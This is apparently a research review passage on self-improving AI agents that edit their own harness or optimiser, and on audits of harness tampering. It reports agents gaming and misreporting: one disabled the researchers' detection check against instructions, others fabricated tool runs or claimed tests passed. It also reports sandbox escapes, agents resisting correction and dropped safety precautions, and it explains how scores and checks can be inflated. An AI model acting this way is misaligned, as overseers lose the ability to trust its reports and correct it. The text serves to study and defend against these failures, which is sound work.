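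Checking the scores before each update might have prevented this. Stronger models made similar mistakes on a smaller scale. In a later stage, Sol worked mainly on a new set of tasks with images and improved on them by about ten points. Its last edit added a rule that made one type of task in an earlier benchmark impossible, and the score on that benchmark fell from 47 to 38 per cent. The loop included some old tasks to guard against such losses, but none of that type.

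Luna's result and STOP's decline under GPT-3.5 and Mixtral suggest that self-editing depends heavily on the model's ability to judge its own changes. A weak model can make itself worse, rather than just improving more slowly, and then base its next edits on the worse version.

### Is there evidence of acceleration?

A fixed optimiser can raise an agent's score many times, so rising scores alone don't show that self-improvement is speeding up. For that to happen, the optimiser must get better, and the better optimiser must then make further improvements to itself that are at least as useful. A direct test would give optimisers from several successive generations the same starting agent and budget, then compare how much each one improves the agent.

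None of these experiments did that for more than two generations. The Hyperagents transfer test compared the first meta agent with evolved ones and found a large difference, which shows that an optimiser can improve substantially when it starts from a one-line instruction. The ignition test compared AIDE-47 with an optimiser that engineers had spent two years developing, and found no difference. Xu's scores measure how well the evolved harnesses solve tasks, so they do not show whether those harnesses were also better proposers.

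The results that do extend over many rounds look more like levelling off than acceleration. Zhang and colleagues report that progress stops within a few hundred rounds, and that they have not established self-accelerating improvement. In AIDE²'s main run, the gaps between accepted changes were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 versions. They showed no sign of shortening, but there was little reason to expect this because the optimiser was fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, similarly concludes that systems can sometimes improve the way they produce updates, but that there is no evidence yet of reliable acceleration.

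One likely reason for the levelling off is that the agents mostly rediscover good engineering practice. They add memory, shorten prompts, limit output and use standard search formulas, such as the upper confidence bound, which appeared in both Hyperagents and AIDE². These techniques were probably in the model's training data. Once a harness has them, the next improvement is harder to find. Xu's best harnesses performed about as well as Codex and Claude Code.

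These experiments could also have missed some acceleration. Their benchmarks have maximum scores and a fixed set of tasks, so even an optimiser that kept improving would eventually have little left to gain. The ignition test had only three runs on each side. The model also stayed the same within each run, which limits how good its proposals can become. The evidence supports the claim that a system can improve a poor optimiser and carry some of that improvement to new work, but it does not settle whether the same process can keep improving a good one.

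## Why does a changeable optimiser create risks that a fixed one does not?

If the loop can edit its own optimiser, a mistake in round 3 can change how it judges every version from round 4 onwards, and later checks may miss the mistake because it altered them. A fixed optimiser can also mislead its users, by keeping versions that scored well by luck or by exploiting a loophole in the tests. But its tests and acceptance rule stay the same in every round, so people can compare versions from any two rounds, and a loophole gets no wider.

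Fixing the model's weights does not prevent these risks. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) point out that rules on AI self-improvement often depend on whether someone has retrained the model. They hypothesise that rewriting the software around a frozen model can also widen the range of tasks it can do, so audits should track those changes too. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it.

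### What can go wrong with each part

Suppose the company lets the loop behind its database agent edit the whole optimiser configuration. Every edit below could seem reasonable to whoever proposes it:

| Part | Example of an edit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's prompt | Study only successful traces | Later proposals overlook the causes of failure |
| Proposer's tools | Cut every trace to 2,000 characters | Later diagnoses lack the evidence they need |
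| Parent selection | Always build on the highest score | One lucky or inflated version becomes the ancestor of all later ones |
| Acceptance rule | Allow a loss of up to 2 points | Small losses add up over many rounds |
| Evaluator | Accept any answer that contains the right figure | An agent can score by listing several figures |
| Budget | Test on 50 tasks instead of 500 | More bad versions pass by luck |
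| Logs | Store only each version's best run | Neither people nor later proposers see the failures |
| Permissions | Let the agent write to the evaluator's folder | Every descendant inherits the access |

Changes to the proposer are the easiest to recover from. A worse proposer writes worse edits, but an intact evaluator and acceptance rule should still reject most of them. The other changes weaken the checks or the records that people would use to find the problem.

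A rule like the 2-point allowance can fail gradually. Each version may be only slightly worse than its parent, but after ten such steps the score can be 20 points lower. Researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call this bio-creep.

Shah and Kathrotia's experiment shows what a budget and an acceptance rule can prevent. One proposed edit raised the agent's limit from 12 turns to 18. Accuracy jumped on the tasks used to write the edit but fell on the validation tasks, and the agent exceeded its token cap, so the optimiser rejected the edit. A second optimiser, with no cap or validation step, raised the limit to 28 turns. Its agent fixed 17 of 40 held-out bugs, one more than the first optimiser's agent, but used nearly ten times as many tokens per task. An optimiser that could remove its own cap might also end up using many more tokens for little gain.

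If people tighten the safety or permission rules during a run, the archived scores of older versions go out of date. Shah and Kathrotia warn that this can keep unsafe versions in use unless someone retests the older versions.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, classify such failures by the job that the edited code does. It may run a version, score it, select it, record the result or pass something on to later rounds. They also list seven conditions that the code should satisfy:

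- A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it.
- A record matches what happened.
- A computation or decision follows the agreed procedure.
- Actions stay within their permissions.
- Protected files stay intact.
- Each result carries its true source and version.
- Nothing required is missing.

The opening example is a large code change that is mostly harmless, except that two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. This is a failure of recording, because the stored number no longer matches the result. An auditor can classify an edit this way by comparing the code before and after it. The classification doesn't depend on the model's intentions or on whether the new version benefits, so an accidental bug can count as harness tampering.

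### When a version can change its own score

Formal descriptions of self-improvement usually keep the measure of success outside the system that changes. In Gao and colleagues' survey, an agent system consists of models, prompts, memory, tools and architecture. A separate function, $U$, scores the system on each task, and the aim is to maximise the total score.

The harness formula used earlier also keeps $F$ the same for every version. Now let $h$ include whatever parts of the optimiser the loop may edit, and let $F_h$ be the scoring that version $h$ installs. If each version is judged by its own scoring, the loop maximises

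$$F_h(h) = F(h) + \big[F_h(h) - F(h)\big]$$

$F(h)$ is the quality of the work under the original scoring, and the bracketed term is what the version gains by changing the scoring. The loop measures only the sum, so a point from either source counts the same.

The database agent answers 38 of its 50 questions correctly, or 76 per cent. Better answers can add at most 24 points, and the remaining questions are probably the hardest. A one-line edit that marks every answer as correct adds all 24, and so does deleting the 12 questions that the agent fails. A version that improves the agent's answers cannot score above 100 per cent either, so once such an edit is available, the highest score is no longer evidence of good work.

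In ordinary reward hacking, the agent finds a weakness in scoring code that stays the same, so people can repair the code and rescore every version. But if versions have different scoring code, their scores may not be comparable.

### A cheaper test

An edit can weaken the optimiser without changing how it scores any answer. Suppose the acceptance rule requires a score of at least 60 per cent, and a new version has a true success rate of 58 per cent. It should fail, but luck can carry it over the line. The number of test tasks determines how often this happens:

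| Test tasks | Version with a true rate of 58% passes | Version with a true rate of 62% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 83% |
| 50 | 45% | 67% |

An edit that cuts the test from 500 tasks to 50 reduces its cost by 90 per cent. It also more than doubles the chance that the bad version passes, and makes the good one more likely to fail. If the proposer writes five versions, each with a true rate of 58 per cent and tested on a fresh set of tasks, the smaller test raises the chance that at least one passes from 66 to 95 per cent. The edit leaves the threshold and the scoring code unchanged, so a reviewer might reasonably approve it to save money.

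Fewer tasks also make it harder to measure the evaluator's reliability. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) notes that only false passes let a worse change through. It adds that showing a false-pass rate of 5 per cent or less takes about 59 separate tasks that the agent really failed, with the evaluator passing none of them. An evaluator with a rate of exactly 5 per cent would get through 59 such tasks without an error about one time in 20.

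The acceptance rule is one of the most powerful parts of an optimiser, and a weak one can do a lot of harm. As *PACE* (2026) also notes, keeping any change that scores higher lets worthless changes through by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) measured this on three benchmarks with two models. On average, 46 per cent of the updates accepted under that rule were not real improvements. A stricter statistical rule reduced this to 3 per cent and gave a larger final gain.

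Even a rule with a mathematical guarantee depends on records that the loop must not alter. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests. They set a limit, $\delta$, on the chance of ever accepting a version that is no improvement, and divide it among the tests. One of their schedules gives test number $k$ an error rate of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

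The sum of these rates never exceeds $\delta$, however many tests there are. If $\delta$ is 5 per cent, the first test is allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a version, the second 0.8 per cent and the third 0.4 per cent. The program has to count the tests to set each rate. If an edit restarted the count after each test, every test would have an error rate of 2.5 per cent, and after 40 worthless proposals the chance of at least one wrong acceptance could reach 64 per cent.

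Wu and colleagues therefore require that the evaluator, access to test data, the acceptance code and the record of past tests stay out of the loop's reach. Their guarantee also assumes that $U$ does not change. Changing any of these requires a separate argument, because approval under the old rule does not show that the new rule is sound.

### Would an agent want to change its own goal?

Theorists studied self-modification before harness optimisers existed. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, consider an agent that can replace its utility function, the function that scores how well things are going, at every step. The agent plans perfectly and knows what each modification does. Its utility does not depend on whether it has modified itself, only on what happens in the world. Everitt and colleagues show that its behaviour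 depends on how it evaluates the future:

| Type of agent | Utility function that judges the future | Does it foresee how a change will alter its actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | It does best by installing a function that always gives the maximum |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself |
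| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | It makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal by its original function |

One example is a chess program whose text interface has a bug that lets the program rewrite its utility function. A hedonistic agent sets its utility to 1 for every outcome and then has no reason to win. A realistic agent leaves the function alone because it judges the future by its current goal of winning, and its future self would play worse chess if modified. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected value.

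The result for realistic agents is reassuring but has two important gaps. It covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives, so the chess agent might still alter the program that reports who won. A realistic agent also protects a wrong utility function as firmly as a right one, so it will resist designers who try to correct it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) discusses both gaps and distinguishes the reward that the designers intended from the reward that the program computes. If the agent's actions can change the program, an agent that maximises the computed reward may have a reason to tamper with it. This conclusion is tentative because the paper's method, which uses a diagram of what can influence what, can rule out such a reason but cannot prove that one exists.

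One example is a small grid world in which the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The function is corrected if the agent walks past the user, but the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by changing the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting both. An agent that judges the future by its current function, and foresees how a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

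A third agent also uses its current reward function but plans as if that function would never change. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the squares, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. This holds only if the reward depends on the state of the world and the reward function has no direct effect on that world. The reward function's inputs need separate protection. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a GPS fault that makes it appear to have arrived.

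### Imperfect agents

Real systems do not plan perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the reassuring result about realistic agents then fails. In their model, the agent's choices can fall short of the best option by up to $\epsilon$, and each step into the future counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the agent may have lost as much as

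$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

of the value still available to it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss is 0.01 at first, about 1 after 45 steps and the maximum of 10 after 67. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 1 that is 44 steps away counts for only about 0.01 today, so a modification that causes it still seems nearly optimal.

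This is a worst case, and most such agents might do much better. Tětek and colleagues also found that three other imperfections do not compound in this way: slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs about the world and a wrong discount rate. A perfect planner with one of these faults has no reason to make itself worse by its own standards.

An agent can also damage its ability to learn while improving its score. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a learner that separates two kinds of points with a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree lets the learner fit its examples better, so each increase looks worthwhile. But a polynomial of degree 49 can fit any labelling of 50 points, even a random one, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify new points correctly. The paper proves that learning stays reliable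 for every source of data only if there is a limit on the complexity of all the predictors the learner could reach by modifying itself. The closest parallel in a harness is a memory file that can grow until it holds an answer to every test question.

### Does this apply to a search that plans nothing?

Results about the motives of perfect planners may not apply directly to a harness search, which has no utility function of its own and does not model its future self.

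Selection can favour tampering even when the optimiser has no motive to tamper. Suppose one proposed edit in 100 accidentally loosens the scoring. Over 500 proposals, the chance that at least one does so is above 99 per cent. Other accidents will make the scoring too strict, but these lower the score, so the loop tends to discard them and keep the errors that raise it. Shah and Kathrotia similarly argue that a search amplifies shortcuts in the test environment because it keeps whatever scores highest.

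Inflated versions can then spread through the archive. In the earlier example with four versions of the database agent, version D scored 0.64 and had a 29 per cent chance of becoming the next parent. If D also contained an edit that raised its recorded score to 0.95, the Hyperagents formula would increase that chance to 64 per cent, although its work would be no better. (In the main Hyperagents experiments, the evaluator was supposed to stay fixed.)

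The three types of agent also have rough counterparts among search loops. A loop that scores each version with that version's own evaluator resembles the hedonistic agent, because a more lenient evaluator immediately raises the version's score. A loop that uses the parent's evaluator removes that reward but resembles the ignorant agent, because a version's more lenient evaluator doesn't affect its own score, and the loop neither favours nor rejects the change. If the same version also contains a real improvement, the loop keeps both, and the lenient evaluator scores the next generation.

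This argument is limited because selection can only act on proposed edits, and random changes to a program would rarely produce a working edit to the scoring. Language models make such edits more likely because they can interpret test code, but a well-trained model may also avoid them. Experiments are needed to measure how often models propose such edits.

Selection also acts only on the current score, so it gives no particular advantage to edits that delete logs or gain permissions unless they help with the next test. Such edits could still spread by accident alongside useful ones. Deliberately hiding from a reviewer, or accepting a lower score now for more control later, would require the model that writes the edits to plan ahead, and the selection argument does not show that any model does this.

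Even if new versions of the optimiser cannot change the evaluator, they can still exploit its weaknesses and noise, as a fixed optimiser can. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) adds that an accepted edit can change the conditions under which people judge that edit. For instance, managers who find the database agent good at counting may start asking it for forecasts, which the old tests do not cover.

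### The case for letting the optimiser repair itself

If no part of the optimiser can change, its faults remain. In the grid world, the agent that protected its first reward function kept gathering rocks. Evaluators written by people often contain errors, such as the crash bug that AIDE² repaired in a scoring script. If an acceptance rule keeps any change that scores higher, a better statistical test would be a clear improvement, and a capable model might well suggest one.

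Fixing an evaluator and making it too lenient can have the same effect on the score. Suppose the database evaluator expects "240" and marks "240 customers" wrong. An edit that accepts any answer containing the right figure fixes this and rightly raises the score, but it also accepts "between 100 and 240". To find out how much of the rise is deserved, someone has to read the answers that changed from wrong to right and compare them with what the manager asked.

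## Have self-modifying agents tampered with their own tests and records?

The first figures on how often models propose unsafe edits come from the 2023 experiments with STOP, the optimiser that rewrites its own code. STOP ran the programs it wrote in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what code can do. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 separate revisions of the first improver, then searched the text of each for signs that it would run code outside the sandbox. They found such signs in 42 of GPT-4's revisions (0.42 per cent) and in 12 of GPT-3.5's.

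A warning in the starting code did not reduce the number of these revisions. The counts with the warning were 46 and 17, and the small increases could be chance. The models' comments described the change as more efficient or gave a similar reason, and none mentioned anything malicious. A text search cannot show what the code would have done. Still, at a rate of 0.42 per cent, 100 independent proposals would have a 34 per cent chance of including at least one such revision.

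STOP is also an early example of selection favouring rule-breaking. When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, most programs stayed within them at first, but those that exceeded them performed better, so the improver selected them. Revisions also often left out the written limits, supposedly for simplicity. In a separate case, a solution scored an "accuracy" of over 1,000 per cent because the researchers' formula mishandled predictions in an unexpected format.

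Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a version of their coding agent that defeated a check. The model behind the agent sometimes made up its tool use, writing out a command and a plausible result as ordinary text without running anything. In one trace it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a fix, scoring each version of the agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided the problem in three programming tasks.

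One version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits by disabling the researchers' means of detecting the problem instead of solving it, despite an instruction to leave that part of the code alone. The next-best version scored 1.67 and had made real progress, but an optimiser that returned the highest-scoring version would have chosen the one that cheated. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were not hidden. In the main experiments, they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

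### Building a test for auditors

These cases show that tampering happens, but not how common it is. To estimate that, Wang and colleagues had a language model audit the released records of five systems, using the classification of harness tampering introduced earlier. Each finding is labelled with the role of the edited code (execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation to later rounds) and with the condition, or obligation, that it breaks. The database agent's optimiser could break each of the seven obligations:

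| Obligation | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The score counts answers that arrived on time but claims to measure correctness |
| Representational fidelity | The log gives 45 right answers when there were 38 |
| Procedural integrity | The program averages the best three runs when the rule is to average all five |
| Authorisation and access | The proposer reads the held-out questions |
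| Protected files and state | An edit overwrites the answer key |
| Provenance | The archive lists version B's score under version C |
| Completeness | The final score leaves out the 12 questions that the agent failed |

Real harness changes don't come with labels showing which edits are bad, so the researchers planted edits that they knew to be bad or harmless. They took recorded changes from Hyperagents, the DGM and AFlow, and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert between one and five pairs of edits into each. One edit in a pair breaks an obligation, and the other appears to do the same job in the same place without breaking it. In the database agent's optimiser, a bad edit might drop timed-out questions before calculating the score, while its harmless partner would count them as wrong. Because Sol wrote both, an auditor cannot find the bad edits just by recognising Sol's style.

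The test set has 1,765 samples for classification, where the auditor sees which lines to judge, and 1,801 for localisation, where it has to find the tampering in the whole change. The labels depend on Sol having followed its instructions, though people checked a subset. The table gives results for some of the auditors, in per cent, and the cost of the localisation test:

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampering found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost |
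|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 9.4 | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 86.7 | 9.3 | $244 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.1 | 79.0 | 6.2 | $93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6 | 74.9 | 6.3 | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6 | 59.8 | 3.2 | $120 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7 | 48.2 | 35.2 | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 | $4 |

The models differ much more at finding tampering than at judging a marked passage. Luna judges marked passages as well as Opus 5 does, but misses more tampering when it has to search for it. The trained version of Qwen seems to find nearly as much tampering as Opus 5, but it flags harmless edits almost as often as bad ones, so its warnings do little to distinguish the two.

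Naming the type of tampering is harder still. In the localisation test, Luna found 74.9 per cent of the planted edits, but it gave the correct role for only 40.2 per cent of all planted edits and the correct obligation for 46.0 per cent. It therefore mislabelled the role of nearly half the edits it found.

Luna and Sol are from the same family, so they might have similar concepts of tampering. However, Opus 5 did about as well as Sol, which suggests that any family advantage is small. A bigger uncertainty is whether the planted edits resemble natural ones. Sol had to break a specific obligation each time, whereas a real edit may be muddled and not clearly break any obligation.

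### The audit of real runs

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the audit because of its price. Luna examined each round of the main published runs in a single call. Four of the five systems search for better agents or rewrite their own code. The fifth, ScientistOne, automates research. Its agents can change task files and shared settings, but they do not evolve their own harness.

| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Total findings | Notable role |
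|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | Execution (42%) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | Evaluation (38%) |

The DGM had fewer flagged rounds than Hyperagents but more findings per flagged round, about 1.9 compared with 1.3. The systems also broke different obligations. Procedural integrity accounted for half of the findings in Hyperagents and 41 per cent in ADAS, while provenance accounted for 48 per cent in AFlow. The DGM's findings were more spread out, with 27 per cent for records that did not match events and 22 per cent for missing items. The percentages for AFlow and ScientistOne could shift with a few more cases, since 48 per cent of AFlow's findings is only ten cases.

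Wang and colleagues conclude that a monitor focused on one role or one obligation would miss much of the tampering. The variety of tampering supports this, although Luna's problems with labels make the exact shares uncertain.

### How many findings are false alarms?

Luna flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless planted edits, but this does not mean that about 94 per cent of its findings are correct. A real change can contain many edits, and each is another opportunity for a false alarm. If Luna wrongly flagged each harmless edit with a probability of 6.3 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one finding in a completely clean round would be

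$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^k$$

where $k$ is the number of edits. That is 18 per cent for three edits, 48 per cent for ten and 73 per cent for 20. Three harmless edits per round would be enough to produce AFlow's rate, and 20 would nearly produce that of Hyperagents.

This probably exaggerates the problem. Sol placed its harmless edits where tampering was plausible and made them look like they served the same purpose as the harmful ones. Most ordinary edits, such as a clearer error message, should be easier to dismiss. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it may have missed real cases too. The researchers checked a sample of its findings on real changes by hand, but the rates in the table are Luna's own counts, not corrected for false alarms or missed cases.

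The differences between systems are hard to interpret for the same reason. ADAS writes new agents as code, while AFlow edits workflows. If ADAS's changes are larger, it would have more findings even if both systems tampered at the same rate. Dividing the findings by the amount of code changed would give a fairer comparison.

### Bugs, repairs and cheating

The audit ignores motive and benefit, so it puts accidents and deliberate deception in the same category. A logging function that saves a score under the wrong version number counts as breaking provenance whether the cause is a typing mistake or an attempt to mislead, even if the mistake lowers the score.

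Even a helpful change could count as tampering. If AIDE² was not supposed to edit the scoring script it repaired, an auditor could reasonably report the repair as a breach of procedure.

The DGM's rate of 63.1 per cent is therefore consistent with its creators' statement that they saw no malicious behaviour. It does not mean that 63 per cent of rounds contained something like the disabled check, which came from a side study, whereas the audit covered only the main runs. The audit also cannot show how much of any system's improvement was false, because that would require removing the flagged edits and retesting the agents.

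### Findings that stay in the lineage

In the DGM and Hyperagents, some findings from the first ten rounds were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 rounds. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of each run's best agent and counted the findings it had inherited or introduced. The average was 5.2 for Hyperagents, 3.5 for the DGM, 1.0 for ScientistOne and 0.3 for AFlow. ADAS has no comparable figure because its released files do not show which version came from which.

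These totals show that faults can last, but they are not evidence that selection favoured those faults. Longer lineages have more edits, and so more chances for a finding. At the average of 0.94 findings per round, a Hyperagents lineage of five or six edits would accumulate about 5.2 findings without any preference for tampering. A DGM lineage would reach its total in three edits. If the winning lineages were longer than these, they had fewer findings per edit than the average version.

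If tampering helped versions win, the winning lineages should have more findings per edit than versions with few or no descendants. Until that comparison is made, the simplest explanation is that nothing removed the faults. Both the DGM and Hyperagents keep any new version that still works, and neither routinely checks its inherited code for such errors.

### How can a fixed evaluator produce evaluation findings?

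Zhang and colleagues, who built Hyperagents, say they kept the evaluator and the task data fixed, yet about 250 of its 425 findings (59 per cent) concern evaluation.

Other descriptions support the claim that the evaluator was fixed. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which examines how agents evolve, describes Hyperagents as able to revise its improvement procedure but not its evaluator. According to *meta agent*, a documentation page that quotes the released code, the agent can edit files freely during a session, but the program restores the folder containing the evaluation code to its original state before saving the new version. Any edits there would therefore be lost before the next generation.

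Both claims can be true because the audit assigns roles by what code does, not by which component it belongs to. Any code that turns results into scores or judgements counts as evaluation. This includes the hyperagents' own score tracker, which compares the average of the latest five scores with the average of the previous five. A mistake in that calculation would be an evaluation finding, even though the official score would still be correct.

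The paper-review and robot tasks may also have added to the total, because they involve judging and scoring, and an auditor could easily confuse the code that does this with the code that evaluates the agent. Luna's difficulty in assigning roles makes this confusion more likely.

On this reading, most evaluation findings could not have raised the official score directly, but they could still have affected later versions. If the hyperagent's own tracker wrongly recorded an edit as an improvement, the next proposer might build on that edit. The fixed evaluator would then score the resulting agent fairly, but the search would have wasted a round.

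The sources do not show how many of the 250 findings are of this kind. Some could involve code outside the restored folder that still influenced the official results. Counting the findings by file, and noting whether the official evaluator used each file, would answer this. Zhang and colleagues recognise that protecting the test tasks does not prevent an agent from exploiting weaknesses in its training score. They published their logs so that others could audit them.

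### Why AIDE²'s results can differ

The audit's findings and those from AIDE² can both be true. In AIDE², reward hacking on GPU kernels fell from 55 to 32 per cent between the first agent and the last, but that test only measures whether the apparent speed of the programs an agent writes holds up in real use. The audit covers changes to the agent itself, and counts those that break an obligation whether or not they affect the score. An agent could therefore cheat less on kernels while still carrying a faulty logger from an early round.

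The systems also gave their agents different opportunities to game their scores. AIDE² selected agents on private scores, so exploiting the visible score was unlikely to help an agent win. In the DGM's side study, the score depended on records that the agent's own code produced, so editing that code could raise the score directly.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports the opposite trend. Its experiments covered three models and five agent configurations, and compared the score an agent could see with its results on hidden tests. As the agents went from 10 steps to 100, the overall share of optimisations that raised the visible score without a real gain rose from 26.4 to 57.8 per cent. The share was 73.8 per cent on GPU kernels and 46.8 per cent on the programming contests in ALE-Bench.

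This rise happened while agents kept revising their solutions to a task, whereas the fall in AIDE² happened between successive versions of the agent, all tested on the same set of kernels. Both can occur together, because an agent may become more likely to take shortcuts the longer it works on one program, while selection on hidden scores makes each new version less likely to take them than the last.

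Wang and colleagues did not audit AIDE², and its low reward-hacking rate is little evidence of how many tampering findings an audit of its code would produce. Srikanth and colleagues describe the evolved agents as complex and hard to interpret, with some parts that may be unused leftovers from earlier rounds. Auditing each accepted change in AIDE², and running the kernel test on successive versions from the DGM, would show whether reward-hacking rates and the number of tampering findings tend to rise and fall together.

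## Can unsafe behaviour be picked up and passed on to later versions?

An agent can become less safe while its scores rise, without anyone tampering with the tests or records. A useful edit may remove a precaution that no test rewards. Notes from past successes may teach the agent a shortcut that is harmful elsewhere. Outside material, such as a downloaded tool or a set of practice tasks, may also introduce a fault into the harness. Later versions then inherit the problem along with the improvement.

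Suppose the database agent's system prompt tells it to leave out customers' phone numbers unless the manager asks for them. None of the 50 test questions covers this instruction. A proposer could delete it to shorten the prompt, and the score would stay the same or rise slightly.

### Edits that drop a precaution

Fixes often have side effects. The system in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays earlier cases before it lets an agent keep a change to its own rules. Of the 383 changes rejected after a replay, 211 (55 per cent) had fixed the fault that prompted them but made some protected behaviour worse. A check that tested only for the original fault would have accepted all 211. The side effects did not necessarily make the agent less safe. Each replay covered at most two protected cases, so the replays probably missed other side effects.

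*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of safety directly. In one group of tasks, a program had to get a simulated user's consent before acting. Asking cost 12 units and acting cost one. A language model was told to edit the program repeatedly to lower the cost while keeping all the consent rules. For the first three rounds, the tests covered only four of the eight kinds of situation. By the third round, the edits had cut costs by 70.6 per cent on average, but only 15.3 per cent of the 72 programs avoided all unauthorised actions in hidden tests. One faulty program in the study stored a user's consent and kept relying on it after the user withdrew it.

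From the fourth round, the tests covered all eight situations. After 12 rounds, 48 of the 72 programs were still unsafe when each edit built on the previous version, compared with seven when each edit started from the original program. Similar numbers of lineages had been unsafe at some point in the two conditions (63 and 61), so inheritance mattered mainly by making the faults last. No program ended up unsafe when the full tests applied from the start.

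A precaution can also disappear when the order of steps changes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. They let AFlow improve a coding agent for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as its model, and asked both the original and the improved agent for harmful code. The refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent after the improvement, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

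The new workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers and chose one, and it could choose a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. Three attempts also give three chances of avoiding a refusal. If each attempt refused 36.3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse only 4.8 per cent of the time, which is close to the measured 5.6 per cent. This is only a rough check, because attempts at the same request are probably not fully independent. Still, a workflow can become less safe even if the model inside it is as cautious as before.

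Agents can also leave precautions out of the tools they write. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal assistant that wrote a tool in which hiding sensitive details was an option instead of the default. Using the tool in any later task without selecting that option would expose those details.

Shao and colleagues tested tools with 25 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The other was similar but had a security risk, such as unpacking a file that might be malicious. Across eight models, the agents handled the risky task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o. In about half of these cases the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment did not include agents that wrote fresh code for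 every task, so it does not show how much of the risk came from reusing tools.

### Shortcuts learned from experience

Shao and colleagues had a coding agent called SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, fill its memory with lessons from three rounds of fixing real software bugs. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, and 0.6 per cent of the requests succeeded. With the lessons in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent and 20.6 per cent succeeded, while the remaining quarter were neither refused nor successful. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references raised its refusal rate to only 66.9 per cent.

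In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent built up a memory of 100 conversations. It behaved steadily at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases by hand, each with a history in which some action had earned good feedback. With these histories in their prompts, seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8 per cent of cases on average. None of the models did so without the histories. Because the researchers designed the histories, the result shows that memory can mislead a good model, but it does not measure how often ordinary experience does.

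Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, used experience that agents had collected themselves, all of it from harmless tasks. The agents browsed websites or did simulated household chores. Some had a fixed memory, built in advance, and others had one that kept growing as they worked. The researchers then gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks and measured how many succeeded. With a fixed memory, this rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. The table gives the percentages for some of the models on BrowserART, a set of harmful requests for agents that use a web browser:

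| Model | No memory | Fixed memory | Growing memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 50 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 61 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 53 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 77 | 79 | 68 |

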